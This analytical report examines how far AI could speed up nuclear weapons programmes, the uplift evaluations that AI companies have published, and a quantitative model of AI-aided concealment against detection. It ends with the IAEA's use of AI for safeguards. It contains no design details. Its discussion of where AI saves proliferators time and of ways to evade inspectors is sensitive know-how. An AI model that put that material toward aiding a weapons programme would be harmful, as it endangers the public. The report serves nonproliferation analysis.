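Bajema and Zarka (2025) put the question to specialists in *Revolution or Evolution?*, which draws on a year of interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the work, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation posted the paper in January 2026. Between 20 and 42 people answered each core nuclear question, and most respondents came from the United States and allied countries.

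They broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", and that it most helps those who already have expertise and resources. Most thought that predictive AI, which learns patterns from specialised data to forecast or optimise, could aid nuclear design if it had good data. They rated generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, as a modest aid. They expected small gains from 3D printing for non-nuclear parts and doubted its use for the most sensitive ones. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a nuclear weapons programme.

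Bajema and Zarka argue that because the basic science of nuclear weapons is already public, a model that mines it mainly saves a state time. The critical design details are classified, and so presumably missing from the public text used to train a model. The states that hold the classified data have little need of AI, because they have mostly optimised their designs already. But as nuclear-armed states digitise their weapons work, hackers, themselves using AI, may be able to steal that data for others.

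Bajema and Zarka expect the need for tacit knowledge to fall if AI is combined with capable robots, or if models come to match human knowledge in every field. Their survey records opinions about the models of 2025, and nobody tested whether the respondents were right.

### Where the savings would fall

Making fissile material is the most expensive step in building a bomb and needs the largest plant. Bajema and Zarka's respondents thought AI could help engineers optimise enrichment and diagnose faults, though complexity and a shortage of data would limit the help. Allison and Herzog expect AI models to guide decisions about reactors and reprocessing as well. Good early advice could save years, judging by the time Pakistan lost on a bad machine. The state would still have to obtain uranium and build, power and run the plant, and neither paper suggests otherwise.

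Weaponization involves more calculation, so AI could do more there to reduce the staff and time required. Replacing some tests with simulations would also make the work even harder for outsiders to detect. AI would do little to shorten the IAEA's conversion times, which start once every preparation is complete, but it could shorten the preparations themselves. That would bring a real programme closer to the agency's pessimistic assumption that they are already complete. But Bajema and Zarka warn that a design which works in simulation may fail in an experiment. A programme that skips testing to stay hidden gives up its best way of discovering such a failure.

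AI could make a weapons programme's procurement harder to detect. Bajema and Zarka list covert sourcing and the diversion of materials among its possible uses, and a programme that 3D-prints its own parts would place fewer suspicious orders. Montgomery doubts that printing helps as much as people fear. Printers struggle with large components, work slowly, and need manual work before and after printing. Some of the metal powders are already under export control, and an order for them could alert intelligence services, as orders for aluminium tubes once did. A building full of printed centrifuges also gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary ones.

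How much any of this matters depends on who is building.

| Builder | What holds it back now | What AI could save | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced state with nuclear latency | The political cost of deciding to build | Time and people in weaponization, and so some visibility | Fissile material, which inspectors watch |
| Poor state | Few engineers, weak industry, no fissile material | People, and time lost to avoidable mistakes | Plants, equipment and competent management |
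| Terrorist group | No fissile material and no means of making it | Time spent on reading and planning | Stolen material, equipment and practical skill |

Money hardly appears in the table because most of it goes on plant and materials.

Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced members of the NPT that know the whole fuel cycle and have not built weapons. These countries could probably build a bomb without AI. But AI might let them do the weapons work with a smaller team, which is easier to keep secret, so a government that had hesitated for fear of discovery might hesitate less.

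Poor states have the most to learn from AI models, but they probably wouldn't benefit the most. Many of the specialists whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed remarked that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably unable to carry out the answers. Montgomery similarly argues that the states that ask for foreign help are often the least able to use it. Building a custom model instead of using a public one takes computing power, curated data and AI engineers, who seldom work in the same institutions as nuclear scientists. The country most likely to benefit seems to be one in the middle, with decent universities and industry but no weapons experience. Iran before the strikes is an obvious example, though none of the sources here report that it used AI in this way.

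AI appears to help terrorist groups least. A terrorist group can't enrich uranium, however well a model explains the process, so it would have to steal material, and AI could help more with the theft than with building the bomb.

States that already have nuclear weapons can draw on their full classified records when they use AI on their arsenals. The American government's Genesis Mission will apply AI to maintaining and modernising its warheads and to detecting smuggled nuclear material, according to Scientific American. The warhead work improves an existing arsenal without adding a nuclear state. Montgomery thinks 3D printing is also more likely to improve existing arsenals than to add nuclear states.

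### What AI companies have published

Measured results would do more to settle this question than any of these arguments. The natural place to look for them is system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe a new model and its safety tests.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a safety threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately-resourced state programs" working on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for instance by greatly speeding up existing work or lowering technical barriers. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged that its current models fell short of this threshold. Its own tests, however, covered biology. The company said it ran no internal nuclear evaluations and relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which had been evaluating its models under a partnership dating from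 2024. Anthropic doesn't publish the results, and it doesn't see most of the detail because the NNSA, to protect secret information, shares only high-level metrics and guidance.

The same card gives far more detail on biology. In one trial, Anthropic split twenty molecular biologists with PhDs into a group that could use Claude and a group that had only the internet, and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed plans for new biological workflows. The Claude group scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly judge any single plan likely to succeed. The card reports no similar controlled comparison for nuclear weapons.

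The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. Of the seven, only Anthropic had reported a trial by mid-2025 that measured how much a model helped people, and that trial was about acquiring biological weapons.

Secrecy explains much of the gap. Grading an answer about weapons design requires knowing the right answer, and the right answers are classified. Anthropic has written that this makes the risk hard for a private company to evaluate alone. Wendin Smith, then a senior NNSA official, told Axios that the agency's expertise made it "uniquely situated" to help (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024). Publishing detailed scores could itself be harmful, since a list of the tasks a model gets right would show a weapons programme which of the model's answers to trust.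 Anthropic and the NNSA have published an accuracy figure for a classifier that flags worrying nuclear conversations, but it measures how well the filter works, not how much an unfiltered model would help.

Anthropic concentrates on biology because it considers the largest possible consequences, such as a pandemic, to be biological. A trial measuring how much AI helps a state build a nuclear weapon would also be very hard to run. Twenty volunteers can draft a laboratory plan in three days, but a weapons programme employs many people for years and needs facilities, such as an enrichment plant, that a trial could not provide. A trial could cover only the desk work, where people already expect AI to help.

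Bajema and Zarka want researchers to establish a baseline of weapons-relevant ability across many models and repeat the tests often. Shaw, Herzog and Potter point out in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that a laboratory's decision about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. The absence of public results therefore matters more now, because outsiders have almost no evidence for judging such a decision on nuclear grounds.

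### Skill at calculation

Models have improved a great deal since the arguments of 2025. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from working theoretical physicists. An expert in the right specialty would typically need about a day or less to solve one, and experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. AI agents worked on the problems without human hints, using web search and writing their own programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. In several cases the graders first marked Astra wrong, then found that the error was in the human solution.

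This weakens two of the sceptics' points. Bajema and Zarka treated made-up answers as a serious obstacle for anyone relying on a public model, but the best models now make very few errors on well-defined calculations. Bajema and Zarka also stressed that a model is only as good as its training data, yet Astra and Opus each solved 46 of Chandra and colleagues' new problems without web access. The physicists attributed this partly to memory, because the models seem to have learned much of the research literature. The data argument still holds in a narrower form, because weapons design has no comparable public literature. Only classified tests could show whether a model could work out the missing parts from general physics.

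A state that wants secrecy would probably rather run a model on its own machines than send questions to an American company that monitors for misuse. The two open-weight models in the test, which anyone can download, did much worse. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21. The size of the gap is uncertain because Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once and may not have tested the strongest open models available.

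Calculation was never the main thing that kept countries from the bomb. The first nuclear states built theirs with computers far weaker than a modern phone. Chandra and colleagues tested AI agents only on problems with known answers that a program could check, and most of these applied established methods to a slightly different case. Many tasks in a weapons programme can't be checked this way, such as finding out why a machine keeps breaking. The one problem that every agent failed was a little closer to such tasks. It gave the agents a curve and asked for the equation behind it, which Chandra and colleagues compare to a researcher trying to discover what produced slightly imprecise data. This is weak evidence, because it is only one problem and its wording was tricky.

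The physicists don't think their result shows that the agents are good all-round researchers. In their experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when the first is too hard, so human experts still have to set the direction. This is more reassuring when it comes to a terrorist group than a state. Chandra and colleagues believe that even the weakest agents they tested would do substantially better with a person checking the work and asking for corrections, and a government with a nuclear programme already employs physicists who could do that.

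## Will detection keep pace with AI-aided concealment?

A government that wants to build a bomb in secret has to weigh the chance of discovery. AI could help it hide, but could also help inspectors and intelligence services find it. Allison and Herzog modelled this contest mathematically in the same article in which they argued that AI makes a bomb easier to build. The article won one of the journal Risk Analysis's best paper awards for 2025. Its most alarming result is that even a large detection programme hardly helps if concealment improves fast enough. That result depends on a few numbers they had to choose without much data.

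### Hedging, hiding and sprinting

The chance of discovery affects both whether and how a state seeks a bomb. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes four approaches. A hedging state settles for nuclear latency and puts off the decision to build. A hiding state works in secret and hopes to reveal the weapon only once it is built. A sprinting state races for the bomb openly. In sheltered pursuit, a great power tolerates the effort because it wants something else from the state, as the United States did with Pakistan during the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

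States that try to hide a nuclear weapons programme rarely succeed. By Narang's count, 19 states have tried to build nuclear weapons and ten have succeeded, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. Six of the ten sprinted, three were sheltered by a major power, and one, South Africa, hid its programme. Nine other states tried to hide and failed, according to Switzer's (2024) review of Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*. American officials suspected South Africa, but had limited ability to observe programmes in the Southern Hemisphere. Outsiders discovered most of the other hidden programmes, including those of Iraq, Libya and Syria, though Narang thinks Syria came within weeks of finishing its reactor.

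Only major powers can sprint, and they all have nuclear weapons already. Narang therefore expects most future builders to hedge or hide. Shaw's *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (2022) concludes that governments should prioritise finding hidden programmes.

Allison and Herzog expect states to move between these strategies as detection gets better or worse. A cautious government hedges within the law when detection is strong, but finds hiding more attractive when it weakens. If detection suddenly improves while a state is partway through a hidden program, the state might pause, give up, or sprint for the bomb before anyone can stop it.

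### The index

Allison and Herzog call their measure of the contest the Relative Advantage Index, or RAI:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Here t is the number of years after 2025. P is the technology that helps a state build a weapon in secret, such as 3D printing, simulation software and AI. D is the technology that helps others detect the work, such as satellites, sensors and software that searches trade records. A negative index means that detection is ahead. P and D have no units. Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, which reflects a widely held view that detection is comfortably ahead.

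P grows along an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The term e^(−gt) equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards zero, so P begins at 120/6 = 20 and climbs towards a ceiling of 120 at a speed set by the growth rate g. D rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis, as they did after finding Iraq's secret programme. Allison and Herzog compare these steps to two real upgrades, the swabs that inspectors take to find traces of nuclear material and the routine use of high-resolution satellite images.

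The gap between P and D determines the chance that others discover a secret programme:

chance of discovery = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

If detection is far ahead, the exponential term is close to zero and the chance is close to 100 per cent. If concealment is far ahead, the fraction vanishes and only the 10 per cent floor remains, since no secret is perfectly safe. The chance is 55 per cent when P and D are level, 98 per cent when detection leads by ten points, and 12 per cent when it trails by ten. (An earlier formula in the article, without the floor, has a sign the wrong way round, so that discovery would become more likely as concealment improved. The published results fit the version given here.)

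Allison and Herzog assume that secret weapons programmes start at a rate of 0.05 a year worldwide, or one every twenty years on average. Multiplying that rate by the chance of escaping discovery and summing over ten years gives R, the expected number of undetected attempts. R is an average, so it can exceed 1. If attempts occur independently, the probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

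### The fastest case, step by step

The three scenarios differ only in g. "Limited AI" uses 0.23, which makes P double about every three years at first, roughly the recent pace of 3D printing. "Disruptive AI" uses 0.33, which makes P double in 25 months, the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4 and o3. "Transformative AI" uses 1.19, which makes P double in seven months, in line with the fastest measures of AI progress in 2025.

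In the fastest scenario, concealment overtakes detection when P reaches 50:

120 / (1 + 5e^(−1.19t)) = 50

Dividing 120 by 50 gives 2.4, so 5e^(−1.19t) = 1.4 and e^(−1.19t) = 0.28. The natural logarithm of 0.28 is −1.273, so t = 1.273/1.19 = 1.07 years, or about thirteen months.

The chance of discovery then falls quickly. It is 99.9 per cent after six months, when P is 32, and 75 per cent after a year, when P is 48. By eighteen months P is 65 and the chance has reached its floor of 10 per cent. The upgrades in years 3 and 7 raise D to 55 and then 59, but P is already 105 by year 3.

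Almost every attempt before the crossing therefore fails to stay secret, and nine in ten of those afterwards succeed. The rate of undetected attempts after the crossing is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 a year, and 8.93 years of the decade are left:

R ≈ 0.045 × 8.93 = 0.40

The probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−0.40), or 33 per cent.

The same shortcut, 0.045 times the years left after P passes D, comes within about 0.01 of the published result for each of the three scenarios. It also shows that R can't go above 0.45, its value if detection were at its floor for the whole decade. The basic model's result depends almost entirely on the date when P passes D. Allison and Herzog's own tests support this, since changing how steeply detection falls made very little difference.

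### A large detection programme

Allison and Herzog then add a "moonshot", in which governments improve detection by 12 points in year 1 and by 10 in each of years 3 and 6. D ends at 82, and the 0.4 in the discovery formula becomes 0.6. The technologies Allison and Herzog suggest include AI-enhanced monitoring, heat-sensing satellites and a worldwide network of particle sensors. The last column of the table covers another variant, in which governments make more attempts when concealment is far ahead.

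| Scenario | Year P passes D | Undetected attempts in ten years | Chance of at least one | Undetected attempts if governments are opportunistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 | 0.17 | 16% | 0.17 |
| with programme | not within ten years | 0.00 | 0.3% | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 | 0.26 | 23% | 0.36 |
| with programme | 7.2 | 0.13 | 12% | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 | 0.40 | 33% | 1.44 |
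| with programme | 1.4 | 0.39 | 32% | 0.90 |

In the slowest scenario, the programme appears to eliminate the risk partly because the calculation stops at ten years. P reaches 80 in year 10 and passes 82 about four months later. Over fifteen years, with no further upgrades, the shortcut gives about 0.21 undetected attempts with the programme and 0.39 without it. The programme postpones the crossing by four years, which is very useful but does not eliminate the risk.

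In the fastest scenario, the upgrades delay the point at which P passes D by only four months. P passes D shortly after the upgrade in year 1, so the upgrades in years 3 and 6 come too late to matter. Near the crossing, each additional point of detection delays it by nearly eight weeks in the slow scenario and by about ten days in the fast one.

Allison and Herzog say that when growth is steep, bringing an upgrade forward by two years helps more than doubling its size. This is true in the fastest scenario, though the gain is small. Moving the ordinary year-3 upgrade to year 1 delays the crossing by about seven weeks, while doubling it in year 3 causes no delay. In the middle scenario, size matters more. Detection is still ahead in year 3, so moving the upgrade earlier barely delays the crossing, but doubling its size delays it by half a year.

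### Opportunistic governments

The model so far assumes that the number of attempts stays the same however easy hiding becomes. Allison and Herzog also consider a version in which governments make more attempts as their chances improve. The rate starts at 0.05 attempts a year and can rise to 0.2. It rises most steeply when P is about 40 points ahead, on the reasoning that governments find small changes in the balance hard to judge. Allison and Herzog have in mind two or three more states that currently hold back.

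This makes little difference if concealment improves slowly, because P never gets far enough ahead. In the fastest scenario, R rises from 0.40 to 1.44, and the chance of at least one undetected attempt rises from 33 to 76 per cent. With the detection programme, R is 0.90 and the chance is 59 per cent. The chance of discovery is at its floor with or without the programme, but the programme now helps because it holds P's lead to 38 points instead of 61, which tempts fewer governments.

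The printed equations don't quite reproduce the figures for this variant. They give about 1.34 instead of 1.44 for the fastest scenario, 0.92 instead of 0.90 with the programme, and 0.42 instead of 0.36 for the middle scenario without it. The order of the scenarios doesn't change.

A leader deciding whether to hide a nuclear programme has to guess how good foreign intelligence is, and several have guessed wrong. The number of opportunistic attempts may therefore depend as much on what leaders believe about AI as on what it can do.

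### How good is detection now?

Allison and Herzog say they chose the 0.4 in the discovery formula to match a detection target of about 90 per cent, which they attribute to the IAEA. In the 2002 IAEA glossary they cite, the figure applies to inspections of declared stores of material. When inspectors decide how many items to check, they choose in advance how likely the checks should be to reveal that a given amount is missing. The two settings then in use were 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low"). Neither is the probability of finding an undeclared plant.

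There seems to be no figure for the odds that the IAEA would detect hidden nuclear activities. Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, expects the agency to base its targets for hidden activities on how often it analyses information about a country or visits a site. Such targets measure the agency's effort rather than its odds of success.

The 90 per cent figure also doesn't fit the starting values. In the discovery formula, a 90 per cent chance requires a lead of only about five points. With a lead of 30 points, a secret programme has less than one chance in 100,000 of escaping discovery, yet one of ten attempts, South Africa's, succeeded. South Africa's odds would presumably be worse today, since it built its weapons before the Additional Protocol and commercial satellites. However, the count of successes can't include programmes that are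 still hidden.

The size of detection's lead matters a great deal if concealment improves slowly. If P starts at 45 instead of 20, so that discovery is about 90 per cent likely in 2025, P passes D within nine months even at the slowest growth rate, and the expected number of undetected attempts rises from 0.17 to about 0.41. Allison and Herzog may well be right that changing the starting gap by 20 per cent either way makes little difference, but they are wrong that their results hold whatever the gap, as long as detection begins ahead.

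Evidence is mixed on how far detection is actually ahead of concealment. An article on the political science site Good Authority, which compares how accurately American, British and German agencies tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War, finds that Western intelligence had "a remarkably good record". But a three-year Pentagon study concluded in early 2014 that the means of finding undeclared facilities were "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist", according to the Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*. Both can be true if agencies are good at detecting that a country has a programme but bad at finding all of its facilities.

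### Attempts and growth rates

The rate of 0.05 attempts a year is better supported. Allison and Herzog assume that each of about ten advanced states that have held back from nuclear weapons has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of starting a secret programme. As a check, they take the four secret programmes that outsiders uncovered between 1991 and 2024, exclude two that began before 1991, and get 0.06 a year from the remaining two. But two events are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.2, and R changes in proportion. The count also omits programmes that nobody found, which are the ones the study is about.

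Allison and Herzog also give each attempt a single chance of discovery, although a real programme lasts for years. If the 10 per cent floor applied to each year separately, a six-year programme would have a 47 per cent chance of discovery even when detection is weakest. This would make the fast scenarios much less alarming.

The article overstates what raising the detection floor would achieve, though. It says at one point that lifting the floor from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. The equations give a cut of about 6 per cent, because the share of attempts that escape detection falls from 90 to 85 per cent. The article's appendix agrees with the equations, finding that lowering the floor from 25 to 5 per cent raises the risk by about a quarter.

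The growth rates are based on progress in 3D printing, computer chips and AI models, none of which measures how well a state can hide a nuclear programme. In the slowest scenario, language models level off at about the standard of a capable graduate student, but results on physics problems that Chandra and colleagues set in 2026 suggest that the best models have already passed that. This doesn't make the fastest scenario correct, because AI can improve very quickly while concealment improves slowly if the hard part is still hiding a factory.

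### The ceiling decides the fastest case

The programme fails in the fastest scenario because Allison and Herzog cap P at 120 and D at 82. With those limits, faster growth can only make detection fail sooner. They describe the cap on P as a stand-in for the physical limits on producing bomb material, but set it at about twice the level that detection reaches without the programme.

Suppose instead that physical limits stop P at 70, because even a well-advised builder still has to hide an enrichment plant. With the same fast growth, the expected number of undetected attempts is about 0.38 without the programme, almost as high as before, but about 0.04 with it. In this case, detection is effective even against very fast growth.

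Allison and Herzog tested other ceilings only between 100 and 140, all above 82, so concealment eventually beats detection in every test. Nobody knows whether 70 or 120 is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between countries. A high ceiling is more plausible for a state that already has fissile material out of inspectors' reach, as Iran may, since it would have only weaponization left to hide.

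In the scenarios, AI also improves concealment at three different speeds, while D follows the same path in all of them. Allison and Herzog say that AI might greatly improve surveillance too, but leave this out of the fastest scenario, where it would matter most. They argue that detection tools, unlike AI models, have few buyers and need slow official approval. This is a good reason to expect a lag, but a weaker reason to expect that ten years of seven-month doublings in AI would do nothing for detectors.

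Allison and Herzog present their index as a heuristic for organising thought about the problem, not as a prediction. The browser version that accompanies *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (2025) lets readers change the inputs and is labelled "a conceptual framework, not a forecast". The percentages in the table are best read in the same way.

### What it implies for policy

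Allison and Herzog conclude that governments should invest in detection early. They also conclude that if concealment improves very fast, governments will get more from controlling the enabling technology and reducing demand for bombs. They propose a Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative in which governments, the IAEA and technology companies would develop sensors and inspection tools together. To slow concealment, they suggest export controls that cover AI models anyone can download.

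The advice to start early holds up under most of these changes, because detection tools take years to build and an upgrade that arrives after the crossing may do little. It is less clear how much to spend. Allison and Herzog write that the cost is modest compared with the losses it would avert, but their equations don't include costs. Bas and Coe also give a reason for caution. In their model of two rival states, one works on a bomb while the other watches imperfectly and attacks when the bomb seems imminent. Better monitoring, or measures that delay the programme, can encourage a state in this model to try for a bomb, presumably because a rival that sees more clearly can wait longer before attacking. In Allison and Herzog's equations, better detection can only reduce the number of attempts.

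When growth is very fast, the case for controlling the technology is less certain because it depends heavily on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 120, slowing growth from the fastest rate to the middle one cuts the expected number of undetected attempts from 0.40 to 0.26, far more than the detection programme does. With a ceiling of 70, the programme reduces that number more than slower growth would.

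Reducing demand lowers the risk under all of these assumptions. R is proportional to the rate of attempts, so halving that rate halves the risk regardless of the ceiling, the growth rate or the starting gap. This follows from how Allison and Herzog set up the equations. They mention security guarantees but have no evidence about which measures would halve the rate of attempts.

Detection also helps only if somebody acts on it. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all built their weapons under the protection of a great power. Switzer, following Narang, writes that the United States and China could have stopped them and chose not to.

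## Can AI help inspectors find hidden nuclear activity?

The IAEA collects more information than its staff can study, and it uses AI mainly to sort it faster. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 verification visits in 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The number of visits was similar in 2023, when inspectors made slightly more than 3,000 to over 1,300 facilities and other locations and spent more than 14,000 days there, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The IAEA has put its core group of inspectors at about 275, so each averages roughly 50 days a year in the field.

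The flow of data has grown much faster. At the end of 2022 the agency was receiving data from 1,782 cameras, electronic seals and other unattended devices at 159 facilities in 32 countries, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office. The volume of data was more than three times that of 2016.

The IAEA can't simply hire more inspectors. Since the 1980s its members have mostly kept its regular budget flat after inflation, and only that budget can pay inspectors, because voluntary contributions might stop. When prices rose in 2022, the agency asked for a 9.9 per cent adjustment to the next year's budget and got 4.9 per cent. Meanwhile, 58 power reactors were under construction, on top of 438 in operation. One fuel plant Japan is building at Rokkasho will need eight or nine more inspectors, from a division that has about 80. Rafael Grossi, the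 IAEA's director general, told NDTV that nobody can expect the agency to "hire 50 more inspectors" each time a new reactor starts, and that it needs AI instead.

### What the software does

| Use | What goes in | What the software flags | What a person does next | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance video | Camera images from declared plants | Movements of spent fuel containers | Reviews the flagged scenes and completes a report | In use at some plants |
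| Satellite images | Repeated pictures of the same places | New buildings, digging, unusual traffic | Compares the change with what the state has declared | Images in use, automatic sorting in trial |
| Trade records | Shipping and company data | Firms that resemble known smugglers' suppliers | Traces the owners and the goods | In trial outside the IAEA |
| Open-source text | News, technical journals, websites | Items likely to bear on a state's nuclear work | Confirms or discards each item | In use |
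| Plant signals | Weights, radiation readings, flows | Readings that don't match the plant's records | Measures again and asks the operator | Automatic measurement in use, learning systems proposed |
| Test-ban monitoring | Ground, ocean and air vibrations | Events that several stations picked up | Checks each event and its likely cause | In use |

AI has gone furthest in video review. Cameras beside reactors and storage ponds record day and night, and someone has to review the footage. There is especially much to review at CANDU power plants, a Canadian design, when they move casks of spent fuel from ponds to dry storage. Inspectors customarily use software that flags motion. Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, trained neural networks to recognise cask movements. Servers run the networks on transmitted footage, and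 the inspector gets a list of flagged events and a partly completed report. In tests the networks were far more accurate than motion detection. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised this kind of software at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, according to its report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

The European Union has its own inspectors, who review thousands of hours of footage in Luxembourg. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has built them a tool that it credits with cutting manual review by 98 per cent, but that figure doesn't show how often the tool misses something in the footage people no longer watch. All the footage comes from plants that governments have declared, so it might reveal an operator removing spent fuel, but not a secret plant.

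Satellite images can help inspectors find secret nuclear plants. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, in *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, list four routine uses of these images at the IAEA: checking what states have told the agency, planning inspections, watching known nuclear sites for changes, and looking for undeclared activity. The agency now also buys radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud, and images from satellites that pass over the same place often. Software can compare two images of one place and mark what has changed, so analysts don't have to search every image by eye. It is much harder to tell what happens inside a new building, because an enrichment plant may look like any other factory from above.

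Trade records can point to a secret plant before anyone builds it. The Additional Protocol requires a state to report its exports of certain nuclear equipment, and the IAEA also studies other trade information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative ran the best published trial so far of machine learning on such records, but it did not determine how many of its leads were real smugglers.

The IAEA uses machine learning to collect and rank open-source text, and an analyst decides what is relevant. The agency reports gains in efficiency but has published no figures for accuracy. It has also installed a chatbot, mainly for office work, that runs on the agency's own computers without an internet connection.

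Signals from inside enrichment plants are easier to interpret because the amount of uranium-235 entering a plant should equal the amount leaving it. The uranium enters and leaves as a chemical compound in steel cylinders. American laboratories developed the Unattended Cylinder Verification Station, which identifies each cylinder, measures its uranium-235 and transmits the result without an inspector. The IAEA first proposed such a device in 2007. A prototype arrived in 2022, and the United States transferred a system to the agency in the year to June 2025. That was about eighteen years after the proposal, whereas in Allison and Herzog's scenarios AI-aided concealment overtakes detection within two to seven years.

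Reprocessing plants are harder to monitor because small measurement errors add up. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Software still at the proposal stage would learn the normal pattern of a plant's flows, weights and radiation and flag days that didn't fit. That could make it harder to divert plutonium unnoticed within the measurement error.

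### Earthquakes and explosions

AI has a longer record in detecting nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs about 300 monitoring stations that record vibrations in the ground, low-frequency sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactivity. The 1996 treaty has never entered into force, but the stations are operating.

Software first groups the signals from different stations that appear to come from the same event. Analysts then review the resulting list of events and assess what kind each one was. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, while an earthquake happens when rock slips along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. An event many kilometres down is almost certainly an earthquake, since nobody can drill a test shaft that deep. If radioactive gas escapes, it shows that an explosion was nuclear.

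A program called NET-VISA handles the first step by calculating which set of events most probably produced all the signals, given how often earthquakes occur in each region and how reliably each station detects them. In tests that its developers published in 2013, it missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the software then in use, and it found some that human analysts had missed. The CTBTO's analysts now use it as an additional check.

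Detecting underground nuclear tests is an easier problem than finding a hidden plant. Seismic stations record tens of thousands of events every year that a program can learn from, and an explosion shakes the rock even when the tester muffles it. But the program has learned mostly from earthquakes, because the modern network has recorded very few nuclear explosions, including North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017.

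### Why most alarms would be false

Hidden nuclear plants are so rare that even a very good detector will flag mostly innocent sites. Suppose software searches satellite images, trade records and published text for signs of nuclear work at 100,000 industrial sites, two of which are hidden nuclear plants. The software catches 90 per cent of hidden plants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites. An analyst then spends a day on each flagged site, dismisses 95 per cent of the innocent ones and keeps 90 per cent of the real ones.

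| Stage | Innocent sites | Hidden plants (on average) | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 99,998 | 2 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Flagged by the software | about 1,000 | 1.8 | 1 in 560 |
| Left after the analysts' check | about 50 | 1.6 | 1 in 32 |

If each visit took ten days of inspectors' time, visiting every site the software flagged would take about 10,000 days, or some 70 per cent of the time inspectors spent in the field in 2023. If analysts checked the flagged sites first, the visits would take about 520 days, but the checks would take analysts another 1,000 days, or a year's work for four to five people. The saving would be smaller if analysts looked at the same pictures as the software, because both may well make the same mistakes about innocent buildings.

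Making the detector more sensitive barely helps. If it caught 99 per cent of hidden plants instead of 90, it would find only 0.18 more plants on average. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent helps far more, because about one in four of the sites left after the analysts' check would then be a hidden plant. Searching fewer places also helps. If intelligence narrowed the 100,000 sites to 2,000 without excluding either plant, about one in 12 flagged sites would be a hidden plant even before the analysts' check.

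The IAEA already narrows its search. For a growing number of states, its staff work out every route by which the state could get enough material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They sort the routes into two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more, and pay closer attention to those that are faster or involve more sensitive material. AI would probably be most useful within this system, looking for particular steps on those routes in particular countries.

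False alarms also matter more in some uses than in others. If video software wrongly flags a forklift, an inspector can dismiss it after a glance at the picture, but if a search wrongly flags a warehouse, the agency may have to question a government. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sets out the usual steps when inspectors find an anomaly. They ask the state to explain, request more information, repeat their measurements, and may finally ask for a special inspection, which goes beyond their normal access. Fifty such inquiries a year about innocent buildings would lose the agency a lot of goodwill. The agency also has less right to inspect undeclared places in states without an Additional Protocol in force, which in June 2025 included 47 states with safeguards agreements.

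### Using a machine's finding against a government

Software learns to recognise cheating from examples, and there are very few. The secret programmes that outsiders have uncovered, such as those of Iraq, Libya and Syria, used different technologies and were hidden in different ways. Kim (2024) notes a similar shortage of data on failures in nuclear systems. Developers can instead train software on normal activity and have it flag departures from it. This suits a plant where the same cask makes the same journey every week, but most departures are due to repairs or a change of shift. Training on staged examples of cheating also helps, but they cover only the methods that developers thought of.

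A government hiding nuclear activity will also adapt. Once it knows that analysts use software to look for new fences and security posts, it can avoid building them. It can also use language models to fill the internet with invented papers and news reports, which would take analysts time to check even if they believed none of them. At a January 2025 workshop with AI experts, the IAEA considered how advances in AI might undermine safeguards as well as improve them. Physical evidence is harder to forge. Inspectors wipe surfaces in a building, and laboratories can measure the enrichment of uranium particles too small to see. These particles are difficult to clean out of a whole plant.

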